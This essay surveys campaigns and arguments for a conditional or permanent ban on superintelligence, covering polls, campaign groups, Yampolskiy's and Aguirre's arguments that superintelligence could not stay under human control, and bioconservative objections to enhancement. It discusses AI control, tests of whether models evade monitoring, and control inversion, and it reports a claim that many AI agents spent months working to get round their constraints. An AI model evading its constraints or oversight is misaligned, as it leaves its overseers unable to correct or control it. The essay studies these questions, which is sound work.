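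Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors working within the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day delay, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests 60 to 90 days, according to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026). Amodei also wants governments to be able to pause training if a company's precautions fall behind the risks.

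The delay is a fixed-term pause that recurs with every model. When it ends, the company may proceed, whether or not anyone has learned anything. The power to halt training is more like the Existential Risk Observatory's treaty, because a government would have to find a reason to use it. Anthropic's measures might slow the arrival of superintelligence, but they would not prohibit building it.

### Whether proof of safety would end the objection

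Asking whether someone would still object to superintelligence if it were proved safe sorts these positions better than their titles do. The answer helps show whether a person's stated condition is also their reason for objecting. The question is artificial. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can prove superintelligence safe and would settle for an acceptably low risk, and some researchers think lasting control is impossible in principle.

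"Safe" is ambiguous. A superintelligence might never hurt anyone and still run everything, with parliaments passing only the laws it approved of. A proof of safety could show that the machine would do no harm in the ordinary sense but leave open who would be in charge.

A proof of alignment would leave some people with little to object to. Yoshua Bengio, who signed both the October statement and the declaration, wants people "to safely advance toward superintelligence" and wants the public to have a stronger say in how. Kaplan's reason for avoiding AI that improves itself without human oversight is uncertainty about alignment, which a proof would remove. It would remove most of MIRI's case too. Scher and colleagues write that they are mainly motivated by worries about misalignment and AI takeover. They also mention unemployment, war and surveillance states, which people could still bring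 about with a perfectly obedient machine, and they expect some supporters to join for those reasons alone.

PauseAI's members would still want to know who controlled the machine. In *Pause World*, the pause campaigner Holly Elmore imagines that after a treaty people would ask how much they should build rather than how much they can. She hasn't ruled out the answer being "some" or even "a lot".

OpenAI's leaders would keep an objection that Bengio might drop, an unusual position for a company trying to build superintelligence. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if it were too far beyond human understanding, so a proof of alignment would not by itself justify building a system of unlimited intelligence. This separates the question of whether a machine is safe from how far it should surpass humans. Their opposition is still conditional, since the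 limits on intelligence could rise, and OpenAI has so far offered no mechanism that would hold it to them.

Mowshowitz has moved in a similar direction. He signed in 2025 on the understanding that superintelligence was a bad idea under present conditions. In *AI #197*, in December 2026, he wrote that nobody has a good plan even for an aligned superintelligence, and that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one without such a plan. In *Being Against Handoverism*, he adds that every plan he knows of, other than not building superintelligence, either hands control to AIs or is at least as bad. Proof of safety would no longer be enough for him. He would also want a credible account of what people would do afterwards, and if nobody could give one, his conditional opposition would in effect be permanent.

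Stop AI argues that no experiment can show that a superintelligence will stay safe forever, "so we should never build it". A proof of permanent safety would answer that argument. But the group also believes that human thought should always remain "at the forefront of intelligence", so its members would still object to a harmless machine that was far more intelligent than people. Only this second belief makes their opposition strictly unconditional.

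The October signatories would differ on whether a proof of safety would be enough. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and thinks it would probably break the "operating system" of civilisation. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls creating it dangerous, unnecessary and immoral. A proof of safety would satisfy Moore if he means that creating it is immoral because it is dangerous, but not if he means that people shouldn't create such minds at all.

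### Why people who mean "never" sign "not yet"

Joe Allen is probably among those whom no proof would satisfy. He worked as a rigger on concert tours until the pandemic, then wrote about the dangers of technology and became "transhumanism editor" of Steve Bannon's podcast, *War Room*. Gold's *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular* describes him speaking in March 2026 at First Baptist Church in Dallas. Allen, who calls himself a tech-Luddite, told several hundred parishioners that the "tech elite" wanted to replace God with a religion of AI. He said he objects to people treating AI as a god that knows better than they do what is good and true, not to modern technology as such.

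A safety test cannot resolve that complaint, because a superintelligence that was reliably right about everything would make people more likely to treat it as a god. Allen also complained in September that ordinary people are subject to billionaires' decisions and that "we were not consulted" (Smith, 2026, *AI loses a Dallas debate*). A vote could resolve this second complaint, at least if Allen's side would accept losing.

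Allen left the podcast to help start Humans First, an advocacy group that held nine town halls in March 2026. Its organisers include Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump, and Alexander McCoy, who runs its outreach to the left. At a meeting in a Manhattan church, Spitfire News reported, speakers with backgrounds in left-wing organising addressed a mostly liberal audience while Allen, a Trump voter, sat in the back corner. The Center for AI Safety, which organised a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, incubated the group before it became independent.

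The group's demands are modest considering how strongly Allen feels. It backed a Florida bill that would require a parent's permission for a child to have a companion chatbot account, and it wants politicians to refuse money from eleven AI companies and their big investors. Allen and Humans First both signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for a ban on superintelligence "until" scientists and the public agree.

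Supporting a conditional prohibition on superintelligence while wanting a permanent ban isn't necessarily inconsistent. As long as nobody can show that superintelligence is safe, the two forbid the same thing. Someone who wants it never to exist loses little by supporting the conditional version and gains Nobel laureates, unions and a senior figure from the AI industry as allies. McCoy told the Manhattan audience that he had made "weird bedfellows" in this fight, including people he agrees with on practically nothing else.

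The October statement's wording makes it even easier for an unconditional opponent to sign. A prohibition "not lifted before" two conditions hold could remain in place after they are met, so the opponent can sign without saying anything false. The declaration's "until" is a worse fit, because most people would take it to mean that the ban ends once developers have met the conditions.

Some supporters of AI would prefer an honest "never" to a condition. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who attacked the October statement, said he would have stayed silent if its signatories had written that "we shouldn't do this ever". The condition "until proven safe" worried him because he couldn't see how research could proceed under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he supposed the condition was a compromise to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz suspects that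 Ball is wrong about how he would have reacted. But Ball has a point, because people can take "never" as an expression of values, like a call to abolish war, whereas a condition sounds like a rule that officials will one day apply to a particular laboratory.

The alliance is risky for those who sincerely mean "not yet". If researchers did solve the safety problem, these conditional supporters might find that many of their allies had no intention of lifting the ban. Unconditional opponents also take a risk, because they have helped to teach the public that safety is what matters. A company that could demonstrate safety would then have a strong claim to proceed.

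### The polls and the public's veto

The Future of Life Institute published a poll with its October statement. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read that superhuman AI would significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, and that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They also read that supporters expect "enormous benefits" and critics "extreme risks". Many respondents had probably not thought much about the subject before, so these descriptions may have affected their answers.

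The headline result was that 64% did not want superhuman AI under current conditions, while 5% wanted developers to build it as quickly as possible. The 64% combines 30% who thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI with 34% who would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) mentions both answers, but Hardin's press release gives 64% as the share who think nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, although nearly half of those people had chosen "never". In answer to a separate question, 64% also supported an "immediate pause" until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

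The 5% figure understates support for superhuman AI. Bryson Gillette counted 16% as "bought in", including those who wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes. Another 16% were ambiguous. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but he could reach that figure only by including the undecided and people content with business as usual. A fairer comparison is 64% against 16%, which is still a large majority for caution.

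Answering "never" in a poll doesn't necessarily mean unconditional opposition either. Respondents may have chosen it because they thought superhuman AI was wrong or because they doubted anyone would make it safe, and the survey didn't separate these reasons. The answers about benefits don't suggest general opposition to transhumanist aims. Of those surveyed, 58% considered ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 53% thought the same of expanding human capabilities and consciousness. But 61% considered the transformation of human society and values a good reason not to develop it, and 66% thought the same of possible extinction.

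The Future of Life Institute ran a second poll, of 1,004 likely voters, on 19 and 20 February 2026. *New Poll* (2026) gives a margin of error of 4.7 points. Respondents rated their agreement with the principle that developing superintelligence should be prohibited until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. 69% agreed, 9% disagreed and 22% did neither. The published results show no separate "never" answer. Someone who wanted a permanent ban might have agreed because the principle was close enough to their view, or disagreed because it didn't go far enough, so the results don't show how many such people were in either group. The rise from 64% in the first poll to 69% isn't evidence that opinion hardened, because the two polls put different questions to different populations. Both polls also come from an organisation that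 campaigns for the policy.

Whether the 30% who chose "never" could block superintelligence depends on how much support counts as "strong public buy-in", which the October statement doesn't specify. If American opinion stayed as it was in 2025 and researchers then satisfied everyone open to persuasion, including the ambiguous and the unsure, support would rise to 70% at most. That would be enough if the condition required a simple majority. If it required three-quarters of the public, the 30% could block superintelligence for as long as they held their view, however good the evidence of safety.

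A reader of Mowshowitz's blog asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met the two conditions, and concluded that the prohibition would last "more or less forever". That overstates it, since people have enthusiastically accepted many technologies, though often after seeing them work. In vitro fertilisation alarmed many people before 1978, but far fewer once they had met healthy children conceived that way. The October conditions would require strong public support for superintelligence before anyone had built it.

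Campaigners can reply that the public ought to have a veto. Voters may refuse a nuclear power station or a motorway without showing that it is unsafe, and superintelligence would affect them much more. This is a reasonable defence of the condition, but it means that even if developers met every scientific test, the public could still refuse because of religion, attachment to human pre-eminence or plain dislike.

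## Whether superintelligence could ever stay under human control

The October statement assumes that developers might one day show superintelligence to be safe and controllable. Some opponents think nobody ever could. They can reach a permanent ban without any religious objection or dislike of machines, because they start from an ordinary worry about safety and add a claim about what is possible. Their argument goes roughly like this:

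1. People would have to control a superintelligence for as long as it existed.
2. A much less capable party can't guarantee control over a much more capable one.
3. A single lasting failure might be irreversible.
4. So no developer could ever meet a condition of safety, and nobody should build a superintelligence.

The conclusion also needs the premise that nothing short of a guarantee is good enough. People board aeroplanes without a guarantee of safety. The third step is meant to justify a stricter standard for superintelligence, because airlines learn from crashes but humanity might not get the chance to learn from losing control of a superintelligence.

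### Yampolskiy's case

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued for the second step at greatest length. He told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that he had worked on AI safety for almost a decade before he concluded that control was impossible. He compares a controlled superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. This "perpetual safety machine" could never make a mistake, even after it improved itself or someone hacked it, and he doesn't believe complex software can meet that standard. He says nobody has produced a safe human either, since employees steal and spouses cheat. But humans are roughly equal in power, so a group of them can restrain one. They couldn't restrain something far more intelligent than all of them together. He therefore wants a permanent ban, not just a pause.

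Yampolskiy's academic paper *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and distinguishes four kinds of control. In Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI*, he illustrates them with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, in the middle of the motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at a gym because the passenger could do with a workout.

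The first car obeys the passenger but is dangerous. The last may be good for the passenger's health, but the passenger doesn't control it. Yampolskiy thinks the two in between only trade some safety for some control, so humanity can be "protected or respected, but not both".

He also offers a proof that explicit control must fail. Suppose someone orders an obedient machine to disobey. If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also disobeyed. This proves very little, since a sergeant who ordered a platoon to disobey would not lose control of it. The paradox shows that no agent can carry out every possible order. People who worry about superintelligence want something much weaker, such as a machine that stops when they tell it to.

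Yampolskiy's case against delegated control is better. Yudkowsky once proposed that a superintelligence should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Yampolskiy objects that these improved people would not be us. A machine that acted on their wishes now would overrule living people in favor of people who don't exist.

Most of the rest of the paper surveys impossibility results from other fields. Yampolskiy argues that controlling a superintelligence would require solving several problems that mathematicians have proved unsolvable. His recommendations in 2022 were milder than his present ones. He wanted people to consider limited moratoriums and partial bans, and he urged safety researchers to work harder because they could make AI safer, even if never completely safe.

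### Aguirre's fern

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, relies more on differences of speed and scale. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, part of Keep the Future Human, he asks the reader to imagine running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster. The staff would do about two years' work in a working week. If the staff were a superintelligence, the boss would also be unable to understand most of what they were doing. Aguirre compares this to a fern controlling General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wanted, the two are so different that the word "control" would not apply.

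Aguirre supports the comparison by citing Ashby's law of requisite variety, a result in control theory. In his rough version, a control system needs as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has ways of varying. But the law concerns only the outcomes that need controlling. A thermostat can do little except switch the heating on and off, but that is enough to control a room's temperature, because it doesn't need to control each of the trillions upon trillions of molecules in the room. People might likewise need to control only a few things about a superintelligence, although a superintelligence, unlike a room, might try to outwit them.

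Aguirre's "Control Inversion" (2025) argues that superintelligent agents would take power away from the people who built them. Aguirre counts a system as under meaningful control only if people can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that people trying to control a superintelligence would face a faster and more strategic opponent. Even a perfectly aligned machine, in his view, would think too quickly and deeply for people to supervise it meaningfully. He adds that companies in a race would neglect precautions, though this argument depends on present social conditions, which laws could change.

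Aguirre stops just short of saying that superintelligence could never be controlled. He writes that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", and a footnote explains that he chose "approaches" partly out of hope that somebody might build a general intelligence by totally different methods and prove that it had certain safety properties. In "Control Inversion" he allows that such systems might in theory offer a route to controllable superintelligence, if developers took extreme care and expanded the systems' abilities gradually. Keep the Future Human also leaves people free to go further after "strong safety guarantees" and a global dialogue. Aguirre therefore supports a prohibition that could be lifted, but only under very demanding conditions.

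### Tools instead of superintelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay he revised in March 2025, Aguirre (2023) treats AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Humans have all three, so a machine with all three could replace them. Aguirre wants governments to prevent that combination, partly by capping the computation developers may use, and companies to build what he calls Tool AI in the meantime.

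In *Engineering the future*, from Keep the Future Human, Aguirre argues that the safest AI tools have only one of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was brilliant but could only play Go. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially clever. Systems with two of the properties would be more useful but would need more care. Aguirre accepts that tools can be dangerous, but compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. He thinks scientists with good tools could achieve almost everything people hope to get from AGI, but admits that cures for diseases would take longer and considers this a real drawback.

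Yampolskiy also wants narrow systems, but he conceded in Digital Disruption's *How Superintelligent AI Could Destroy Us All* that the boundary is fuzzy, because people could quickly repurpose an advanced enough narrow system. Aguirre's proposal has a similar difficulty. He would let developers combine many tools into a highly general and highly capable system, as long as people could monitor it and no single part came close to AGI. Whether the result was still a tool would depend on how much people let it do by itself. A company could turn an advisory system into an agent without changing its code, by telling staff to approve whatever it suggested. Aguirre sees this danger and asks when the human role will shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead".

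### How a small yearly risk adds up

The demand for a machine that never slips sounds excessive until one considers how long it would have to last. Suppose that in each year there is a 0.1% chance that people permanently lose control, whatever has happened before. The chance of keeping control for one year is 0.999, for two years 0.999 × 0.999, and for a thousand years:

0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.37

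If the risk of losing control were a constant 0.1% a year, people would have about a 37% chance of keeping control for 1,000 years and about a one in 22,000 chance of keeping it for 10,000. With a smaller constant risk, the chance would fall more slowly but still shrink towards zero.

The result changes a great deal if the risk isn't constant:

| Yearly risk of permanent loss of control | Chance of keeping control for 100 years | For 1,000 years | For 10,000 years |
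|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| Starts at 0.1%, then each year is 1% lower than the year before | 94% | 90% | 90% |
| Starts at 0.1%, then each year is 1% higher than the year before | 84% | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, the yearly risks add up to only about 10% however long people wait, so the chance of keeping control never falls below 90%. In general, people have some chance of keeping control for ever if the yearly risks have a finite sum and none of them is 100%. The third row is closer to Yampolskiy's view, since he expects control to get harder as the machine improves. In that row, the yearly risk reaches 100% in just under 700 years.

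Engineers might reduce the risk by learning from experience. The risk could also fall because nobody knew at first whether the design was sound. Suppose there is an even chance that a design is sound and will never fail, or that it is flawed and has a 0.2% chance of failing each year. The risk in the first year is again 0.1%, but it falls over time because each year without a failure makes it more likely that the design is sound. The chance of keeping control for 1,000 years is now 57%, and it never drops below 50%.

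A world without superintelligence has risks too. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, including one in ten from unaligned AI. That leaves roughly 7% for everything else, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, or about 0.07% a year. These figures are educated guesses. If the 0.07% stayed constant, humanity without superintelligence would have about a 50% chance of surviving 1,000 years. Building a superintelligence that removed all the other dangers but carried its own constant risk of 0.1% a year would lower that chance to 37%. If the new risk were added to the old ones, the chance would be 18%. But if the other dangers amounted to 0.2% a year, humanity would have only a 14% chance without superintelligence, and building one that replaced them with the 0.1% risk would raise it to 37%.

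The comparison is rough because losing control is not the same as dying out. Yampolskiy accepts in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that losing control might only mean that people were no longer in charge. Someone who thinks a benevolent machine would govern well will care less about the 0.1% than someone who thinks human self-government makes the future worth having.

Aguirre argues that if people wait until superintelligence is safe, almost everyone will still get the benefits, whereas if they rush they may lose everything. Suppose that humanity spends a century on research, at the background risk of 0.07% a year, and learns to build a superintelligence that removes the other dangers and carries a risk of only 0.01% a year. Its chance of getting through the 1,000 years would then be about 85%, compared with 50% if it never built one and 37% if it built one immediately. If Yampolskiy is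 right that no amount of research would help, which this calculation doesn't test, never building one is the best of the three options.

### Programs that people can check

Much of the case that control is impossible depends on results about arbitrary programs. Rice's theorem, as Yampolskiy states it, is that no effective method can decide whether a program will show a particular non-trivial behaviour. This rules out a method that gives the right answer for every program, but some particular programs can still be checked. A programmer can see, for example, that three lines of code that add two numbers and stop will never do anything else. Developers could therefore run only programs that they had managed to check, though they would have to reject some harmless ones.

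A similar reply applies to *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016). The paper assumes that a superintelligence will include every program that a universal Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer) can run, on input that may be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would then require people to simulate the superintelligence, which they can't do. The result doesn't apply to a system designed so that the assumption is false.

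Yampolskiy accepts that people can completely verify a program that plays noughts and crosses, but he argues that a restricted intelligence "cannot outperform", so anything simple enough to check would be too limited to count as superintelligent. His argument depends on this claim, which he asserts more than he proves. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so a simple checker can sometimes verify the work of a much more intelligent designer.

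Aguirre wants a safety guarantee to consist of a probability and a reason to believe it, as in other industries where failures kill people. This standard is more attainable than perfect safety. He hopes AI will help engineers prove, for instance, that a human can shut a system down.

Even so, a proof covers only what somebody has stated precisely. Engineers might prove that an off switch works but not that the machine will never talk people out of using it, because that depends on the people. This reply also doesn't help the companies now trying to build superintelligence, because their models consist of enormous sets of numbers produced by training, and nobody designed those numbers for people to check.

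### Whether shared values would make control unnecessary

Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers whom Yampolskiy quotes, argue that an AGI's greater intelligence is no threat as long as it strives only to help people achieve their own goals. If they are right, the argument fails at its first step, because a superintelligence might not need to be controlled at all.

Yampolskiy replies that an adviser with exactly our values "would not be very useful". But a doctor can want the same outcome as her patients and still be useful to them, because she knows more medicine than they do.

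It is harder to say what it would mean for a superintelligence to share the values of creatures who understand much less than it does. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans aligned with ants, meaning that they do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. In one version, a disease spreads that the humans could have stopped if they had spent some time learning about the world. But humans who did so would soon be acting for reasons that no ant could understand, and the ants would have to trust them.

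Shared values might also make the yearly risk fall. An agent that wants people to flourish has a reason to keep wanting this, and Yudkowsky has suggested that an AI could in principle improve itself while keeping its preferences stable. Most of the danger would then come at the beginning, when developers had to get the values right and find out whether they had succeeded. Aguirre doubts that anyone knows how to do either. He points out that some psychopaths know how they are supposed to behave and can act as if they care when it suits them.

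This reply won't satisfy people who object to losing influence as well as to being harmed, because they would have little say even under a superintelligence that loved them.

### "Not yet shown" and "impossible"

Yudkowsky noted years ago that people use "impossible" to mean either that somebody has proved something impossible from stated axioms or that "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy quotes this and says he is seeking the first kind of impossibility. Yudkowsky also warned that anyone who calls friendly AI impossible is making a claim about every possible mind, which a single counterexample would refute. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence about how hard it is. The researcher Tobias Baumann put the chance of solving alignment, in a narrow sense, at about 80%, after allowing for the views of more pessimistic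 colleagues.

Yampolskiy's results show at most that nobody can have complete control and complete safety with 100% certainty. His conclusion that no controllable design exists goes well beyond that, and he has admitted to Digital Disruption that one of his proofs could be mistaken. An opinion piece in Scientific American more confidently cited his 2022 paper for the claim that "we now know there is no solution". The comparison with perpetual motion also makes the argument look stronger than it is. Physicists reject perpetual motion machines because they would break laws that have survived every test, but there is no equally well-tested law that the less intelligent can't control the more intelligent.

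According to Yampolskiy, thousands of OpenAI agents spent four months in 2026 working together to get round their constraints, and he regards this as confirming what he predicted in 2012. Such failures are good evidence that developers can't fully control the systems they already have. They don't settle whether superintelligence could ever be controlled, just as aeroplanes falling apart in 1900 wasn't evidence that nobody would ever fly.

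Yampolskiy is more convincing when he says that the burden of proof lies with those who claim the problem is solvable, just as an engineer must show that a bridge will stand before it opens. This is a strong reason not to build superintelligence yet, but ruling it out forever would also require knowing that the evidence will never come. Even Yudkowsky, who takes the danger seriously, once said that if people had 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failing, he would feel very relaxed about their chances.

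Yampolskiy has written that the only way to definitively refute his view that superintelligence can never stay under human control is to prove mathematically that AI safety is at least theoretically possible. He is almost certain that nobody will do so. He also says there is no reason to create a replacement for humanity, an objection he could still hold even if someone produced the proof.

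## Arguments from human limits, dignity and equality

Yampolskiy's objection that there is no reason to create a replacement for humanity does not depend on whether engineers could control it. Bioconservatives were making similar objections to genetic and drug enhancement more than twenty years ago. Four writers set out the arguments that opponents of transhumanism still use: Leon Kass, the political philosopher Michael Sandel, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. Although they share the bioconservative label, they do not always agree, and Sandel rejects the kind of argument that Habermas makes.

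### Repugnance

Kass's best-known argument is about human cloning, which began to look possible when scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997. Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, starts from the words people used about the prospect, such as "grotesque" and "revolting". He reasons roughly as follows:

1. Some acts are wrong although nobody can fully explain why. Kass's examples include incest with consent, eating human flesh and mutilating a corpse.
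2. Revulsion at such acts is evidence that they violate something valuable.
3. People feel the same kind of revulsion at cloning a human being.
4. So anyone who wants to allow cloning has to show that the revulsion is only timidity or superstition.

Kass makes a large concession when he admits that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept things that used to disgust them. In 1958 Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people, and by 2021 94% did. Many of those who disapproved in 1958 probably felt what Kass describes, an immediate sense of violation that needed no reasons. BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor* (2025) summarises the complaints of other critics, who regard disgust as an evolved response to dangers such as spiders and a poor basis for public policy.

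Kass can answer that he doesn't rely on revulsion alone. He also argues that a child conceived sexually joins two family lines and is genetically new, while people who order a copy of somebody are making a child to a specification. The strength of these reasons doesn't depend on whether anyone feels revulsion. At most, revulsion shows people where to look for a reason. It is even less help against superintelligence, because few people feel it at the sight of a data centre, while many feel it at the idea of cloning a dead child.

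In *Preventing a Brave New World*, Kass urged Congress to ban cloning, arguing that a ban would also give the country, for the first time, some control over technologies that threatened a "post-human" future.

### The value of a finite life

Kass also thinks death is good for people. He defended this view in a lecture in Jerusalem in May 2000, which First Things published as *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (the Hebrew toast means "to life"). He says he doesn't want anyone he loves to die, and he expects to persuade few readers. He sets aside the usual worries about overcrowding and about rich people buying longer lives than the poor, and asks whether a much longer life would be good for the person living it, even in perfect health.

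Kass gives four reasons to doubt that a much longer life would be a better one. First, people lose interest in what they do. A professional tennis player might not enjoy playing 25% more games, and Don Juan would hardly be happier for having seduced 1,250 women instead of 1,000. Second, people take life seriously because their time is short, whereas Homer's immortal gods drift from one amusement to the next. Third, beauty and love may depend on knowing that things won't last. Fourth, only someone who can die can give up her life for something nobler. Kass allows that learning and friendship may be exceptions, since both can keep growing.

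Even if Kass is right about all this, he has shown only that people need to die eventually, since someone with five hundred years to live would still have a deadline. Kass replies that nobody can say what lifespan would be reasonable. He argues that anyone who wanted ten more good years would then want another ten, so the wish for a little more life is really a wish never to die. But if nobody can say why the limit should be 150 years, it is hard to see why it should be the current one. Bostrom and Ord later developed this point into a general test for status quo bias.

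*Living Forever as Leon Kass*, published in Bioethics Today, accuses Kass of begging the question because he doesn't explain why technologies that let someone "be human longer" are a challenge to being human. Kass's answer is that an immortal would no longer be like us in the way that matters, so anyone who chose immortality would be choosing to turn into someone else. That might be true of a being that could not die, but medicine could at most stop ageing, and an ageless woman could still drown while trying to save a child. She would be giving up centuries of life instead of decades, so her sacrifice would, if anything, be nobler.

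Kass is more persuasive about the young. He says that after enough years most people stop being indignant at injustice, and that hope and boldness return only with a new generation. If the rulers of 1800 had never aged, slave owners might still be running many countries. Radical life extension could therefore do real harm, but largely to society, and Kass had set out to leave social harms aside. A society could also reduce the harm with term limits and compulsory retirement.

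### Talents and children as gifts

Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, asks what would still be wrong with enhancement if it were safe and available to everyone. Athletes already differ in their genes, and few people think this makes sport unfair, so unfairness is a weak objection to a gene therapy that makes athletes stronger and is no riskier than weight training. If the trouble with growth hormone is that only the rich can buy extra height, the government could pay for it. Sandel thinks people would still be uneasy, and that their unease would be justified.

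Sandel argues that enhancement expresses a drive to master things that people should partly accept as given. Parents don't choose their children the way they choose their friends, and this teaches them what the theologian William F. May calls an "openness to the unbidden". Parents who picked a child's traits would lose some of that humility. They would also be responsible for more, and so would athletes. A basketball coach who now blames a player for standing in the wrong place might one day blame him for being too short. Sandel also fears that enhancement would weaken solidarity. Successful people can hardly take credit for talents they were born with, which is a large part of why they owe something to people born without them. If they came to see their talents as achievements, they would feel they owed less.

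Sandel accepts medicine because he thinks healing lets a child's natural capacities flourish. Bostrom and other transhumanists reply that cancer, dementia and a readiness to commit murder are also natural, so being natural is no reason to keep something. Defenders of enhancement also say that it is much like hiring tutors and paying for tennis camp. Sandel agrees, but he is also critical of pushy parents and concludes that something is wrong with a good deal of tutoring and tennis camp.

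Frances Kamm, a moral philosopher, replied in 2005 that a desire for mastery isn't enough to make an act wrong. *Looking for the Kernel of Truth in Sandel's The Case Against Perfection* (Kurtulmuş, 2018) sets out her argument. People may want mastery as a means to something else, such as a healthier child, and so value something outside their own will. They may want it as one end among several and still welcome good things they didn't ask for. Or they may want nothing else. Kamm imagines a scientist of this last kind, who looks for a cure for congenital blindness only because he wants to master nature. He may not be admirable, but his research is certainly permissible.

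Sandel answered that his objection was to enhancement as a "habit of mind" rather than to individual motives. He thinks this habit would weaken unconditional parental love and social solidarity. He also argues that people who change themselves to fit the world give up a deeper freedom to change the world to fit them.

The first half of this answer is an argument about consequences, although Sandel resists that description. Kurtulmuş points out that anyone who weighs harms and benefits can count the loss of humility among the harms. He adds that perfect control over genes would still leave much to luck. If two equally talented sisters joined different companies and one company went bankrupt, the successful sister would still have reason to feel fortunate.

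The second half holds for some enhancements. A clerk who takes a drug to make pointless work enjoyable has less reason to demand better work. But immunity to influenza or a better memory would leave her as able to complain as before. Kurtulmuş thinks Sandel's worry is really about identity, and argues that being open to every possible enhancement is incompatible with being a person at all. That would be a good reason to refuse some changes to oneself, but Sandel set out to show much more.

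The benefits of enhancement might also outweigh its moral drawbacks. The philosopher Thomas Douglas observes that Fukuyama, Kass and Sandel each offer one or a few reasons against enhancement and do not weigh them against the reasons in favour. Parents who could make a child far more resistant to cancer than any human has ever been might reasonably accept a little less openness to the unbidden.

### Being designed by someone else

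Habermas is concerned more with the child's freedom than with the parents' attitude. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003) he argues that people can live together as free equals only if each can regard herself as the author of her own life. A woman whose parents chose her genes to make her musical might feel that they had written part of her life for her. She could never choose their genes, so the relationship would be permanently unequal. Habermas makes an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can safely assume that the child would agree.

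The usual reply is that upbringing also shapes people without their consent, since children don't choose their first language, their religion or their violin lessons. Habermas answers that a child can argue with her parents about the violin, and as she grows up she can drop it or decide that they were right. He thinks she can't contest or undo a genetic choice they made for her in the same way.

There is a difference here, but it is too small to support Habermas's argument. Nobody can undo a childhood of hunger or neglect by arguing about it, while a girl given genes for musical talent can refuse to practise. Sandel adds that a child without a designing parent would still not choose her own traits, because they would come from the genetic lottery. Bostrom thinks a designed child has as much choice over her life as she would if chance had given her the same genes, and probably more if her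 parents have made her healthier and more intelligent.

Sandel and Bostrom may be right about how many choices a designed child has, but Habermas also worries about her relationship with the people who chose her traits. A man who is shy because his parents wanted a quiet child has someone to resent, while a man who is shy by chance does not. Whether designed children would feel this way is an empirical question, and Habermas claims only that we "cannot rule out" such effects. Bostrom replies that critics of in vitro fertilisation predicted severe psychological damage to the children and were wrong. He also argues that if playing Mozart to pregnant women made their children more musical, nobody would ban it on the grounds that a child might one day feel her parents had programmed her.

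The argument is strongest against parents who design a child for one particular life, and weak against parents who only want her to be healthy and quick to learn. As Sandel points out, it doesn't apply to adults who enhance themselves, but it may apply to machines. An AI company tries to set its models' goals in more detail than any parent could set a child's. If one of those models were ever a person, it would have stronger grounds for Habermas's complaint than a designed child would. The Pro-Human AI Declaration would avoid this problem by preventing anyone from designing such a system.

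### Equal rights and a shared nature

Fukuyama makes a political argument in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights depend on a nature all humans share. People differ in strength, looks and intelligence, but he thinks they all have an essential human quality, which he calls "Factor X", that entitles them to a higher status than the rest of nature. People who re-engineered themselves might no longer share this quality with everyone else. They might then claim superior rights, or those who had not changed themselves might lose some of theirs. Because liberal democracy is based on the assumption that everyone has equal dignity, Fukuyama thinks it would be very dangerous to give up the idea of a special human status.

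Kass fears for dignity in a different sense. Kass (2003) writes that turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might too. In an earlier book, he predicted that complete technical control over human nature would turn people into something like contented cows, as in *Brave New World*.

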